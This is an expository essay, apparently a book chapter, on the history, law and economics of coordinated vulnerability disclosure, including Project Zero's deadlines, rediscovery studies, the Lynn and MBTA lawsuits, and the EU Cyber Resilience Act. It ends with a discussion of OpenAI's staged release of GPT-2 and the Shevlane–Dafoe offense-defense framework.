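The average time to fix a flaw fell from 67 days for reports made in 2019 to 52 days for those made in 2021. Schoen also gives an average of about 80 days three years earlier. The change varied by vendor.

| Vendor | Average in 2019 (number of flaws) | Average in 2021 (number of flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 71 days (61) | 64 days (11) |
| Microsoft | 85 days (46) | 76 days (16) |
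| Google | 49 days (26) | 53 days (17) |
| Linux | 32 days (12) | 15 days (5) |
| All others | 63 days (54) | 29 days (14) |

If each group had kept its 2019 share of the reports, the average would still have fallen by about 14 days. About nine of those days come from "all others", a group of several dozen companies and projects that had only 14 counted flaws in 2021. Schoen acknowledges that this group may have improved because researchers picked different targets. Apple and Microsoft became somewhat faster and Google slightly slower.

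The best evidence that the deadline itself mattered is how few repairs came after the grace period. Microsoft fixed 15 of its 80 flaws during the two-week grace period and only four later. If its programmers had been ignoring the deadline, more of the slow repairs should have arrived in the fourth and fifth months. Microsoft's average of 83 days over the three years also suggests that it was working to a 90-day limit, although Schoen attributes some of this to its monthly release days.

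For the open-source browser Chrome, most of the delay came after the code was corrected. Programmers published the corrected code an average of 5 days after the report, but users waited another 25 for a release that contained it. For WebKit, the open-source core of Apple's Safari, the two stages took 12 and 61 days. During those 61 days, anyone could read the corrected code and work out the flaw. A vendor in this position can meet a deadline sooner by releasing updates more often, which is probably safer than rushing its programmers.

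We can't tell from this evidence how quickly the same vendors would have repaired the same flaws without a deadline. Bug bounties, automatic updates and faster release schedules all spread during these years and could also have sped up repairs. A good test would compare Project Zero's reports with reports of similar flaws that came to the same vendor without a deadline, but vendors rarely publish those dates, although Schoen asked them to.

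Google was also an unusual finder. Schoen warns that vendors may act faster on Project Zero's reports because the team is trusted and known to publish when it says it will. Google's well-paid researchers needed neither a bounty nor a vendor's goodwill, and the company was hard to intimidate with a lawsuit. It could also send a vendor dozens of reports, so the vendor knew that missing one deadline would affect its dealings with Google over the next. If Mara told the makers of Tallybox that they had 90 days, they might reasonably wonder whether she meant it. Project Zero's record shows that a powerful finder can get most large vendors to work within 90 days, which is more than OIS managed, but an ordinary finder may have less success.

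### The chance that someone else finds the flaw

While the vendor works on a patch, someone else may find the same flaw. Two studies in 2017 estimated how often this happens and reached very different numbers.

Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied the records of a private group of exploit writers, which they call BUSBY, for the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. The records covered just over 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Ablon and Bogart checked how many of the underlying flaws someone else had since made public. The median share was 5.76% for periods of a year and 0.87% for periods of 90 days. They estimated that an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before someone else made its flaw public.

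Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined 2,679 reported flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They found that a second person or organisation had separately reported 12.7% of them. The share was 3.5% for OpenSSL, 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

These are corrected figures. In July 2017 The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported a figure of 15 to 20% a year from the first version of the paper. That version had a sample of more than 4,300 flaws, according to Naked Security. Reviewers' comments led Herr and colleagues to recheck the records, and they found that some of the duplicates in Chrome's database came from Google's automatic testing system, or one person, reporting the same flaw twice. They published the revision in October.

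The studies differ mostly because they covered different flaws. BUSBY's researchers wanted exploits that would stay useful, and often found flaws by studying code closely. People who report browser flaws for a bounty often use fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of random input until it crashes. Two people running similar fuzzers on the same browser can easily find the same flaw. Other people are less likely to find a flaw that takes a specialist months to find.

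The two studies also counted second discoveries differently. Herr and colleagues could detect a second finder only between the first report and the public patch, because people have little reason to report a flaw after it is patched. Their records also missed some cases. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL credited only one in its records. Ablon and Bogart could follow a flaw for years, but they counted a second discovery only if it became public. Neither study could detect an attacker who found a flaw and kept quiet, which is the case that matters most to Tallybox's customers.

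RAND's low figure also fits poorly with another result in the same report, that a quarter of BUSBY's exploits had become publicly known within 1.51 years. At a steady rate, that is about 17% a year, three times the headline figure. The two calculations used somewhat different sets of exploits, and the 6% is a median of yearly shares, which gives little weight to the years with the highest shares. Anyone who quotes 6% as the yearly chance of rediscovery should probably mention the 17% too.

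A simple formula turns a yearly figure into the risk for a given deadline. Suppose a share *r* of flaws has a second finder within a year, and the chance is the same every day. After a year, a share 1 − *r* is still unfound, so after T days the unfound share is (1 − *r*) to the power T/365. The chance that someone has found the flaw by then is

1 − (1 − *r*)^(T/365).

| Share found again within a year | Within 30 days | Within 45 days | Within 90 days |
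|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (RAND) | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| 20% (close to Android) | 1.8% | 2.7% | 5.4% |
| 90% (assumed) | 17% | 25% | 43% |

If the annual rediscovery rate is 6%, cutting a deadline from 90 days to 45 avoids a second discovery in fewer than one case in a hundred. Rediscovery is then a weak reason for a short deadline, which has to be justified by slow vendors or by attackers who already know about the flaw. At a rate of 90%, someone else has nearly an even chance of finding the flaw before a 90-day embargo ends, though nobody had measured a rate near that in 2017. Whether AI tools had raised the rate had become a practical question by the time deadlines changed in November 2026.

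The Android and Chrome data do not fit the assumption that a second report is equally likely every day. For Android, the formula converts a yearly rate of 21.9% to about 6% within 90 days, but Herr and colleagues measured 20.2% at three months. For Chrome, it gives about 3%, but they measured 9.5%. For each, more than 60% of second reports came within a month of the first.

Part of the reason is that they stopped observing each vulnerability once it was patched, so what they call a yearly rate mostly covers the first few months. If Android's early rate had continued for a full year, the yearly share would have been about 60%. But second discoveries also seem to cluster, perhaps because a new fuzzer or a recent talk sends several people to the same code at once. In that case the early rate would not have lasted, and the real yearly figure is somewhere between the reported rate and 60%. A finder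 who waits 90 days because of the formula is taking a larger risk than the table suggests, and most of that risk comes at the start, before even a fast vendor has a patch ready.

A second finder may also need time before posing a danger. BUSBY's developers took a median of 22 days to turn a vulnerability into a working exploit, though about a third of their exploits took a week or less, and Mara needed only an evening. She found Tallybox's flaw by typing too many characters into a box, which a fuzzer does thousands of times an hour. The higher rediscovery rates for Android and Chrome are therefore a better guide to her risk than RAND's 6%.

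## 2001 to 2026: the part played by law and the state

The security field governed itself only within limits that states set, and those limits changed a good deal between 2001 and 2026. A disclosure deadline works only if the finder is free to publish when it runs out. Google had lawyers to defend that freedom, but most finders did not, and vendors could threaten them with copyright, trade-secret and computer-crime law. The US government also paid for CERT/CC and the CVE list, and several governments later wrote binding rules on disclosure.

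### Two lawsuits

In July 2005 Michael Lynn was due to speak at the Black Hat conference about Cisco's routers, the machines that direct much of the internet's traffic. He worked for Internet Security Systems (ISS), Christopher Klaus's company. Lynn could use a buffer overflow to take control of a router remotely. Jeff Moss, the conference's founder, wrote in *Implications of the Lynn Cisco Research, and Moving Forward* (2005) that nobody had previously proved this could work reliably. The flaw Lynn demonstrated was already known, and Cisco told reporters that its software releases since April had fixed it, according to eWeek's *Lessons to Learn from Cisco vs. Lynn*.

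ISS had reviewed the talk but withdrew it two days beforehand at Cisco's urging. Cisco sent people to the conference to rip about 20 pages out of the printed materials. Lynn resigned from ISS and spoke anyway, because he feared that criminals would find the same technique and build a worm with it. eWeek's *Cisco Suit Settled but Debate Rages* (2005) reported that the two companies sued him and Black Hat for copyright infringement, misappropriation of trade secrets and breach of contract. Lynn settled within 24 hours, giving up his research materials and agreeing not to discuss the flaws in public. Black Hat spent more than three months dealing with lawyers, and a permanent order still forbids it to distribute video of the talk.

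Cisco's *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction (Black Hat Presentation)* (2005) said the company went to court because Lynn had ignored the industry's procedures for responsible disclosure. Georgi Guninski had predicted in 2002 that vendors would use the word "responsible" against finders. The OIS guidelines asked finders to hold back exploit code for 30 days after a fix, and the fix for this flaw was about three months old. Cisco had a better case about the technique, which could make other overflows in its routers more dangerous even after this flaw was patched. The disclosure policies of the time offered little guidance on that problem. The parties settled, so no court decided who was right.

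The second case concerned the Boston subway. In 2008 three MIT students worked out how to copy or forge its fare tickets and planned to present their findings at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group whose lawyers represented them, the students met the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA) about a week before the talk and gave it a confidential report. EFF also says they intended to leave out of the talk details that others would need to repeat the attack. The MBTA sued the students and MIT less than 48 hours before the talk, arguing that the presentation itself would violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

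A judge held a special Saturday session and, according to the Digital Media Law Project, forbade the students to provide any information that would materially help someone attack the fare system. The students cancelled their talk. Ten days later another judge lifted the order, finding that the MBTA was unlikely to win under the hacking law, and refused its request to keep the students silent for five more months. MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2008), reported that by then the MBTA's own court filings had made public enough detail to repeat the attack. The MBTA dropped the case in October, and in December it announced that it would work with the students on the fare system.

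The students' one week of notice was short for a repair that the MBTA expected to take five months, and CERT/CC would normally have allowed 45 days. But the notice also gave the MBTA time to go to court. Posting the attack anonymously and without warning would have carried less legal risk. Moss likewise concluded from Lynn's case that suing finders drives them underground or leads them to publish without telling the vendor.

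In a 2016 survey by the NTIA, part of the US Commerce Department, 92% of researchers said they generally used some form of coordinated disclosure, but 60% cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor. The respondents were all willing to answer a government agency's questions, so the survey may well have missed the most nervous researchers.

### How the law gave way

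Finders had most to fear from two US laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and lets the owner sue, but doesn't define authorisation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing a technical lock on a copyrighted work. Copyright covers software, so a finder who gets past the encryption on a car's software to examine it can break this law without pirating anything. In 2001 the recording industry invoked the act against Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, over a paper on weaknesses in a system for protecting music files. Felten withdrew the paper from one conference and presented it at another that summer.

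The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from section 1201 every three years, and granted the first general one for security research in 2015. It covered consumer devices, motor vehicles and implanted medical devices, and most of it took effect after a 12-month delay, according to IP Intelligence Report's *The Give and Take of the 2015 Library of Congress Sec 1201* (2015). The 2018 version covered more devices and dropped a requirement to work in a "controlled environment", but researchers still had to obey every other applicable law to qualify, according to TLPC's *Section 1201 Security Research Exemption*. A researcher who broke an unrelated law could therefore also breach copyright law. The Copyright Office removed the condition about other laws in 2021, after lobbying by Rapid7 (2021) and with the Justice Department's support.

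The current exemption (Federal Register, 2024) applies only if researchers lawfully acquired the device or have permission from the computer's owner. They must test solely in good faith, in a setting designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to improve security. Nobody opposed renewing the exemption in 2024, and it runs until October 2027. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Office announced on 28 October 2026 that it intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption for another three years, except the one for repairing medical devices.

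The exemption has large gaps. It allows a researcher to bypass a lock, but a separate part of section 1201 still forbids supplying other people with tools for doing so. It gives no protection under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and it doesn't cover tests of AI systems for purposes other than security, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* notes.

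In May 2022, the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. It took its definition of such research almost word for word from the Copyright Office. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer-crime specialists before bringing any charge under the act, and must inform the deputy attorney general before going against their advice. The policy does not protect people who look for flaws in order to extort the owners, even if they call it research.

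The department maintained that it had never been interested in prosecuting such research, so the policy may have done more to inform researchers than to change what prosecutors did. EFF disputed the department's account of the past and found the policy's promise weak. The policy doesn't bind courts, a later administration can withdraw it, and it doesn't affect state laws or private lawsuits. EFF also worried about the word "solely", since many finders want a bounty or a conference talk as well as a repair. Under the policy, an outsider who ignores a company's letter forbidding access can still face charges, which gives vendors some influence over who can be prosecuted.

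Vendors can do more than prosecutors here, because the hacking law depends on authorisation and the owner of a computer can give it. In a safe harbour, a vendor usually declares that testing within stated rules is authorised and promises not to sue over it. The promise binds only that vendor, and only for its own systems. The safe harbour often excludes some products and methods, and the vendor can rewrite it.

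Mara's legal risk depends on where she tested Tallybox. If she ran it on her own computer, the hacking law is hardly a concern, and the copyright exemption should cover any lock she bypassed. The vendor might still sue her for breaking a licence that forbids taking the program apart, unless it had promised not to. If she typed her 300 characters into the login page of one of the ten thousand firms that use Tallybox, she needed that firm's permission, which the vendor's safe harbour can't provide because the server isn't the vendor's.

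It isn't clear that any of this would have prevented the two lawsuits. Cisco and ISS relied on copyright, trade secret and contract law, and the MBTA brought a civil case, which the Justice Department's policy doesn't cover. The students won because a judge doubted that giving a talk counts as breaking into a computer, and because a legal charity represented them.

### Public money and the CVE list

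The Pentagon's research agency paid to set up CERT/CC, and the Department of Homeland Security later became a sponsor of its vulnerability work. These agencies mostly did not dictate the rules, and CERT/CC set its 45-day deadline in response to finders.

The CVE list depends directly on public money. MITRE launched it in September 1999 and runs it under a contract with the Department of Homeland Security. Before the list existed, two companies could use different names for the same flaw, and an administrator comparing their products couldn't easily tell. Many vendors now assign CVE numbers to flaws in their own products, so much of the daily work happens outside the government, but the central service still depends on the government contract.

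On 15 April 2025, news spread that MITRE's contract to run the CVE list would expire the next day and that MITRE would stop assigning numbers. Old entries would have stayed online, but defenders would have had no agreed name for new flaws. The government extended the contract by 11 months just before it ran out. Some members of the CVE board announced a non-profit foundation to end the list's dependence on one sponsor, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened its own database, which it did not intend as a replacement. In March 2026, as the extension was ending, the acting director of CISA said the program was fully funded. A co-founder of the new foundation reported that the money had moved from a discretionary item to CISA's core budget.

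That makes another sudden lapse less likely, though the list still has a single main funder. The scare also made it clear that a field with thousands of companies had gone 25 years without arranging to pay for its own list. Vendors and finders had little reason to while the government was paying.

The government also set an example in how it received reports. In September 2020 a binding order from CISA required federal civilian agencies to publish disclosure policies and, within two years, to open all their internet-facing systems to testing. Each agency had to treat good-faith research under its policy as authorised and promise not to pursue legal action over it. It could ask finders to delay publication for a reasonable, limited time but could not otherwise restrict it. Finders had been demanding these terms from vendors since the 1990s.

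### Export controls

Governments first tried to regulate exploits across borders in December 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods, added controls related to "intrusion software". Its members were worried about companies that sold surveillance tools to repressive governments. The controls covered the systems used to create, deliver or command intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

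An explanation of how to exploit a flaw could count as export-controlled technology. A finder in one country might then need a licence before telling a vendor in another how to reproduce a bug. While the finder waited for the licence, the embargo would keep running and attackers would keep looking. In 2015 HP, which then owned the Zero Day Initiative, pulled out of a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications.

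When the US Commerce Department proposed its own version in May 2015, security companies and researchers objected so strongly that the department never put it into force. The United States went back to the other members, with Katie Moussouris among the experts advising its delegation. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people share to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. American rules with those exemptions took effect in March 2022. Finders had failed to get OIS to listen, but they did better with governments, partly because large vendors were on their side this time.

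### Duties to report

China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products, which took effect on 1 September 2021, apply to finders as well as vendors. The reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act apply only to product makers. They began on 11 September 2026, when ENISA opened the platform that receives the reports, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026).

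| | China's rules | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| What a vendor must report | Vulnerabilities in its products | Vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents |
| First report | Within 2 days | Within 24 hours, with a fuller one within 72 hours |
| Who receives it | The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | A national response team and ENISA |
| Limits on finders | No publication before a remedy without official review; no unpublished details to foreigners other than the vendor | None |

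In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that many other programs use to keep records, and privately told its volunteer maintainers, in line with the standard practice of coordinated disclosure. In December the Chinese ministry suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too. The two-day duty probably did not apply, since Log4j was not Alibaba's software, but the suspension made it clear to other Chinese companies that the ministry expected to be told promptly.

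Foreign critics suspect that China's intelligence services use the reports before vendors can finish their patches. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules had probably contributed to an increase in Chinese state hackers' use of previously unknown flaws. That inference rests mostly on timing, and improvements in the hackers' skills would produce the same increase. The US government also keeps some flaws secret for its own use, after officials from several agencies weigh whether to tell the vendor. But it has to find or buy them, and can't order Mara to hand hers over.

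European law requires vendors to report a flaw only when they know that a malicious actor is exploiting it, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). If Tallybox were on sale in Europe, the company's 24-hour deadline would have started when it learned of the first attack, not when it received Mara's private report. The vendor must also submit a final report within 14 days of having a patch or other remedy.

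Some of these reports will describe flaws that nobody can yet repair, so a collection of them would be worth stealing. More than fifty security experts raised this objection in a 2023 open letter on the draft act, and they also feared that governments would use the reports for spying. The final act partly addresses these concerns. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, in exceptional circumstances the national team that receives a report can delay passing it to its counterparts in other countries, and ENISA may at first see only part of it.

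Most of the act does not yet apply. The product rules, including the duties to have a disclosure policy and to deal with vulnerabilities without delay, apply from December 2027. Organisations that support open-source projects must start reporting then too. The act allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover.

### Whether legal pressure speeds up patches

A law can directly change the share of customers' losses that a vendor bears. In the economists' model, that share affects how long the vendor takes to release a patch. In the earlier Tallybox example, the company bears a quarter of the losses and, without a deadline, releases its patch on day 50. If fines or lawsuits made it bear half, its cheapest release date would be about day 35. If it bore all the losses, that date would be day 25, the same as under the best deadline, without anyone having to threaten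 publication.

Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, found some support for this in practice. They applied survival analysis, the same kind of method as Jones's Cox model, to records from the US National Vulnerability Database, the government's emergency response team and vendors' websites. Vendors patched faster under legislative pressure. They also patched flaws that threatened the secrecy or accuracy of data faster than flaws that threatened to make a system unavailable.

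The two results may be connected. American privacy and accounting laws of that period mainly aimed to keep records secret and accurate, and customers also complain loudly when somebody steals or alters their data. The effect of the laws is therefore hard to separate from the effect of the complaints. No general US law at the time required vendors to patch by a certain date, so the pressure in the study was mostly indirect. The finding makes it plausible that the Cyber Resilience Act will speed up repairs, but this has not yet been tested because the Act's reporting duty is only a few months old. A company could also meet that duty by reporting on time while still patching as slowly as before.

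### What the state could take away

Finders, coordinators and vendors developed the practice of telling the vendor, waiting and then publishing, and they set the 45-day and 90-day deadlines. Legislators acted late and mostly copied the practice. In September 2026, *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's briefing on the EU act, described companies' approach to disclosure as mainly voluntary until then.

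Finders and vendors had help from government-funded organisations in building the system. CERT/CC, which relied on federal money, set the 45-day rule, and a government contractor created the common catalogue of flaws. Without these organisations, rain forest puppy could still have written a policy and Google could still have set a deadline, but a finder with no reputation would have had more trouble getting a vendor's attention, and tracking flaws across products would have been harder.

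The law had even more influence on whether finders could carry out their threat to publish. American courts and officials gradually made it safer for finders to do so, though never completely safe. In China, a finder can still report to the vendor and wait for a patch, but if the vendor does nothing, the finder needs the state's agreement to publish.

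## 2018 to 2022: AI researchers borrow the rules for releasing models

In 2018 machine learning researchers had no routine for delaying publication like the one finders and vendors used. They usually put their papers online, sometimes with the code. When a lab held something back, it was mostly to protect its intellectual property, according to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. That report grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford and had 26 authors, including staff of OpenAI and EFF. They recommended that AI researchers adopt practices from fields with more experience of dual-use work, such as computer security.

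"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", a 2018 report, suggested a confidential way to report flaws in AI systems, which companies took up a few years later. It also raised the question of whether labs should delay or withhold some AI research, as people who find software flaws do with exploits. A lab might assess the risks before publishing, share results only with trusted groups, or offer "central access", which lets customers use a model on the lab's computers without getting a copy. The report warned that companies could use safety as an excuse for commercial secrecy, and recommended that anyone who withheld work explain why in public.

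### GPT-2 in four stages

Three of those 26 people, Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, helped write OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 is a language model, a program trained to predict the next word of a text. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and was trained on 8 million web pages. It could continue an opening sentence or two for several paragraphs, though getting a good result usually took a few tries.

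OpenAI published a paper and the smallest of four versions of its language model "as an experiment in responsible disclosure", but kept back the larger versions, the training data and the training code. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam. OpenAI knew some researchers could rebuild the model, but hoped to limit how many groups did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications of such models.

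| Released in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a much weaker model |
| May | 355 million | It was less open to misuse than the full model, and many groups could already train one like it |
| August | 774 million | Partners had begun studying misuse, and more than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | There was little sign of misuse, and readers found the text only slightly more credible than the previous version's |

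From May, OpenAI also shared the larger versions with selected partners. Cornell University studied whether people believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested how easily software could detect the output.

OpenAI's nine-month delay was longer than the 216-day embargo on Spectre and Meltdown, which chip makers and software companies used to write patches. OpenAI was waiting for researchers to find ways to limit misuse and for the public to become more suspicious of what it read. In coordinated disclosure, the finder keeps a flaw secret while the vendor fixes it. OpenAI borrowed the delay, but no one had agreed to make the public less likely to believe fake news stories, so it was unclear when the delay should end.

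The last stage probably protected very little, because other groups had released larger language models since August. OpenAI still kept to its plan so that other developers would have a complete staged release to learn from.

### Looking for misuse

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2. OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. Some users discussed misusing the model, mostly after the press coverage in February, but they seemed to understand little about machine learning. This discussion had declined by mid-May. A few people announced plans, but OpenAI found nobody writing code to carry them out.

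This evidence is strongest for unskilled attackers. OpenAI could not monitor state-backed groups and knew that several governments had experimented with the model. Until August, the forum users had access to only the two smallest versions. Their inactivity could mean that GPT-2 was not very dangerous, or that withholding the larger versions had worked. OpenAI treated it as a reason to release the full model, which makes sense only if the first explanation is right.

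The partners' results were less comforting. Middlebury's researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further) on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and it produced consistent propaganda for each ideology. In Cornell's survey, readers gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. By this measure, the 774-million version, which OpenAI had released by August, was already almost as persuasive as the full model.

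The closest thing to a patch was a detector, software that classifies text as written by a person or a machine. OpenAI's best detector was right about 95% of the time on text from the full model. Suppose a website receives a million comments and GPT-2 wrote 10,000 of them. A detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of text would catch 9,500 of the GPT-2 comments but also flag 49,500 comments by people, so people would have written more than four in five of the flagged comments. OpenAI thought a usable detector would need an accuracy of 99.9% or better. At 99.9%, the detector would wrongly flag 990 comments.

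### The case for full release

Critics of the staged release also argued from computer security. They said that attackers would build the model anyway, that defenders needed it, and that "security through obscurity" (relying on attackers not knowing something) does not work. People on Bugtraq had said much the same about exploits in 1994. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) took "zero-day" in its title from the security term for flaws that attackers can use before there is a patch. EFF objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up, but did not say whether it should have released the model. Others defended OpenAI, as in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*.

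A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model that writes fake news, so that they could learn to detect it. They published the code, gave the largest version to researchers who asked by email, and released it to everyone some months later. This was close to OpenAI's method, and OpenAI's argument had partly persuaded them to hold back the largest version at first. They eventually released it for reasons put forward by people who favored open release.

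Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, at first criticised OpenAI, arguing that such models weren't dangerous. When Salesforce released its own model, CTRL, in full and at once, he conceded that there were dangers but thought they were a reason for openness. He compared the work to information security research, where people need tools to "expose and guard against potentially malicious use cases".

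Two master's students at Brown University, who had no experience of language models, rebuilt the full GPT-2 and published it before OpenAI did. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues valued the cloud computing at about $50,000 and reasoned that many other people could also rebuild the model. Gokaslan also complained that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them. The deadlines in use actually ran from 45 to 120 days, but they reflect how long it takes to write a patch, so they are a poor guide to how long to hold back a text generator.

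Vanya Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. His claim depends on whether defenders need the model itself. The Grover team found that their largest model recognised Grover's writing with 92% accuracy, and concluded that a generator is the best defence against its own output. Solaiman and colleagues partly disagreed, because they got better results with a detector based on RoBERTa, a model that isn't built to generate text, than with one based on a GPT-2 model of similar size. Training such a detector requires samples of the generator's output, and OpenAI had published samples from all four versions of GPT-2 in May.

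But samples were not always enough. An early detector's accuracy fell to 76% after OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, and researchers need a copy of the model to study the effects of fine-tuning. OpenAI gave the University of Texas a copy for this purpose. So Cohen was right that some defenders needed the model, but OpenAI could give it to them without releasing it to everyone.

The Brown replica is also weaker evidence of what attackers could do than it looks, because the students adapted Grover's published code and Google lent them the computers. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also trained a model of GPT-2's size. He later admitted in *Addendum* that it was not identical to OpenAI's and that he had made mistakes in measuring its quality.

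### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe thought both sides were borrowing conclusions from computer security without checking that those conclusions applied to AI. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* compares how much a publication helps attackers do harm with how much it helps defenders prevent harm. The comparison leaves out other benefits, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so a lab could accept that publishing is bad for security and still have good reason to publish.

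They begin with counterfactual possession, which means having the knowledge even without the publication. The more likely attackers are to discover it themselves or get it from each other, the less publication gives them. The same is true for defenders. A warning helps them a lot when it reveals one hidden flaw among many, but very little when a technology has only one obvious misuse and everybody has thought of it.

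People must also be able to apply what they read. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money and further expertise. Defensive knowledge can help attackers too, since anyone with a copy of a detector of AI-written text can rewrite a text until it passes. Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who is in that zone depends on what the lab releases. A new idea helps experts, code helps less skilled programmers, and a trained model helps people who can't afford to train one. OpenAI had already given the experts most of what they needed when it published its paper in February.

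Defence also requires that somebody look for a fix, that an effective one exist, and that it reach the people at risk at a tolerable cost. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks with ones that had no master key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, although many people in his own field would have done the same.

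Here is how the framework applies to Mara's discovery and to GPT-2 in 2019.

| | The Tallybox flaw | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Quite possibly, since a fuzzer could find it | States might, but most spammers would not |
| Could attackers use it? | Anyone could, once somebody had written a script | Programmers could, but it was hard to control what the model wrote |
| Would defenders learn of the danger anyway? | The vendor might not without Mara's report | Large platforms such as Facebook had their own AI researchers |
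| Is there an effective fix? | A length check removes the flaw | Detectors catch some of the text, and attackers can adapt |
| What does it take to spread the fix? | Ten thousand firms install a patch | Platforms screen what people post, and readers become warier |

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse is often harder to fix than a software flaw, because it exploits a useful social habit that nobody can patch like a line of code. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. The victims trusted a familiar voice, as people do every day, and software to catch such calls might have to listen to everyone's calls. Telling the public to trust nothing would also do harm, because people would then doubt true reports.

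They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases, and would do so more often than publishing software flaws.

### One decision for the whole field

Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They reject the argument that there is no point in withholding work that a lab expects a rival to publish next month.

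A formula from Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, helps to show how much this matters. Suppose people obtain a substitute for a withheld model at an average rate of λ per year. The chance that they still have none after *t* years is

e^(−λt),

and this is also the share of the model's usefulness that releasing it would add for them at that point.

Suppose four other labs could each build a model like GPT-2, and each would release one every two years on average. λ is then 2 releases a year, and the chance that a spammer still has no substitute after nine months is 22%. A lab that takes its rivals' plans as given would conclude that its own restraint matters in fewer than one case in four. But if all five labs held back and there were no other source, the spammer would have no such model.

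Commey includes releases by competitors in λ, which suits a lab that has no influence over its rivals. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave those releases out, a rule better suited to a field in which labs copy each other. Some labs did copy each other in 2019. Hugging Face, which distributes language software, held back a large chatbot model, and the start-up AI21 released only a version of its text generator no bigger than the models already public. Leahy had planned to publish his replica but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

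The Brown students published their model, however, and one copy on the internet was enough to make withholding the others ineffective. This makes the rule harder to follow for models than for software flaws. If a finder breaks an embargo after 40 days, the vendor has still had 40 days to work on a patch, whereas a lab whose rival publishes may have gained nothing by withholding its own model.

Shevlane and Dafoe also advise researchers to judge a whole line of work, not just a single paper. They had GPT-2 in mind. One argument for releasing it was that nobody could control its output well enough for a disinformation campaign, but within months Grover and CTRL could generate text to fit details such as a headline.

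### How the assumptions have aged

In their framework, Shevlane and Dafoe assumed too optimistically that vendors can often patch a software flaw within weeks and that users can easily get the patch, often automatically. Many organisations take more than a month to install a patch, as Verizon's figures showed, and some never install it. Software therefore differs less from AI than they thought, although an administrator who wants to fix Tallybox does have a patch to install.

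They were right that most people could not build their own GPT-2 in 2019, but by May 2024 anyone could train the smallest version in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). The version OpenAI withheld until November 2019 was larger, but by May 2024 models much larger than that were free to download. Withholding a model can delay its spread, but the delay is useful only if someone makes use of the extra time.

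Their framework gives more weight to greater harms, but includes no method for estimating how severe a harm will be or when it will happen. OpenAI had this difficulty with GPT-2. People did later misuse language models in the ways it had feared, but mostly once much better models were available. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) summarises an essay in which Jack Clark looks back on the episode. Clark still thought that well-informed forecasts of misuse tend to come true eventually, but that AI researchers have a poor record of predicting its timing, scale and severity.

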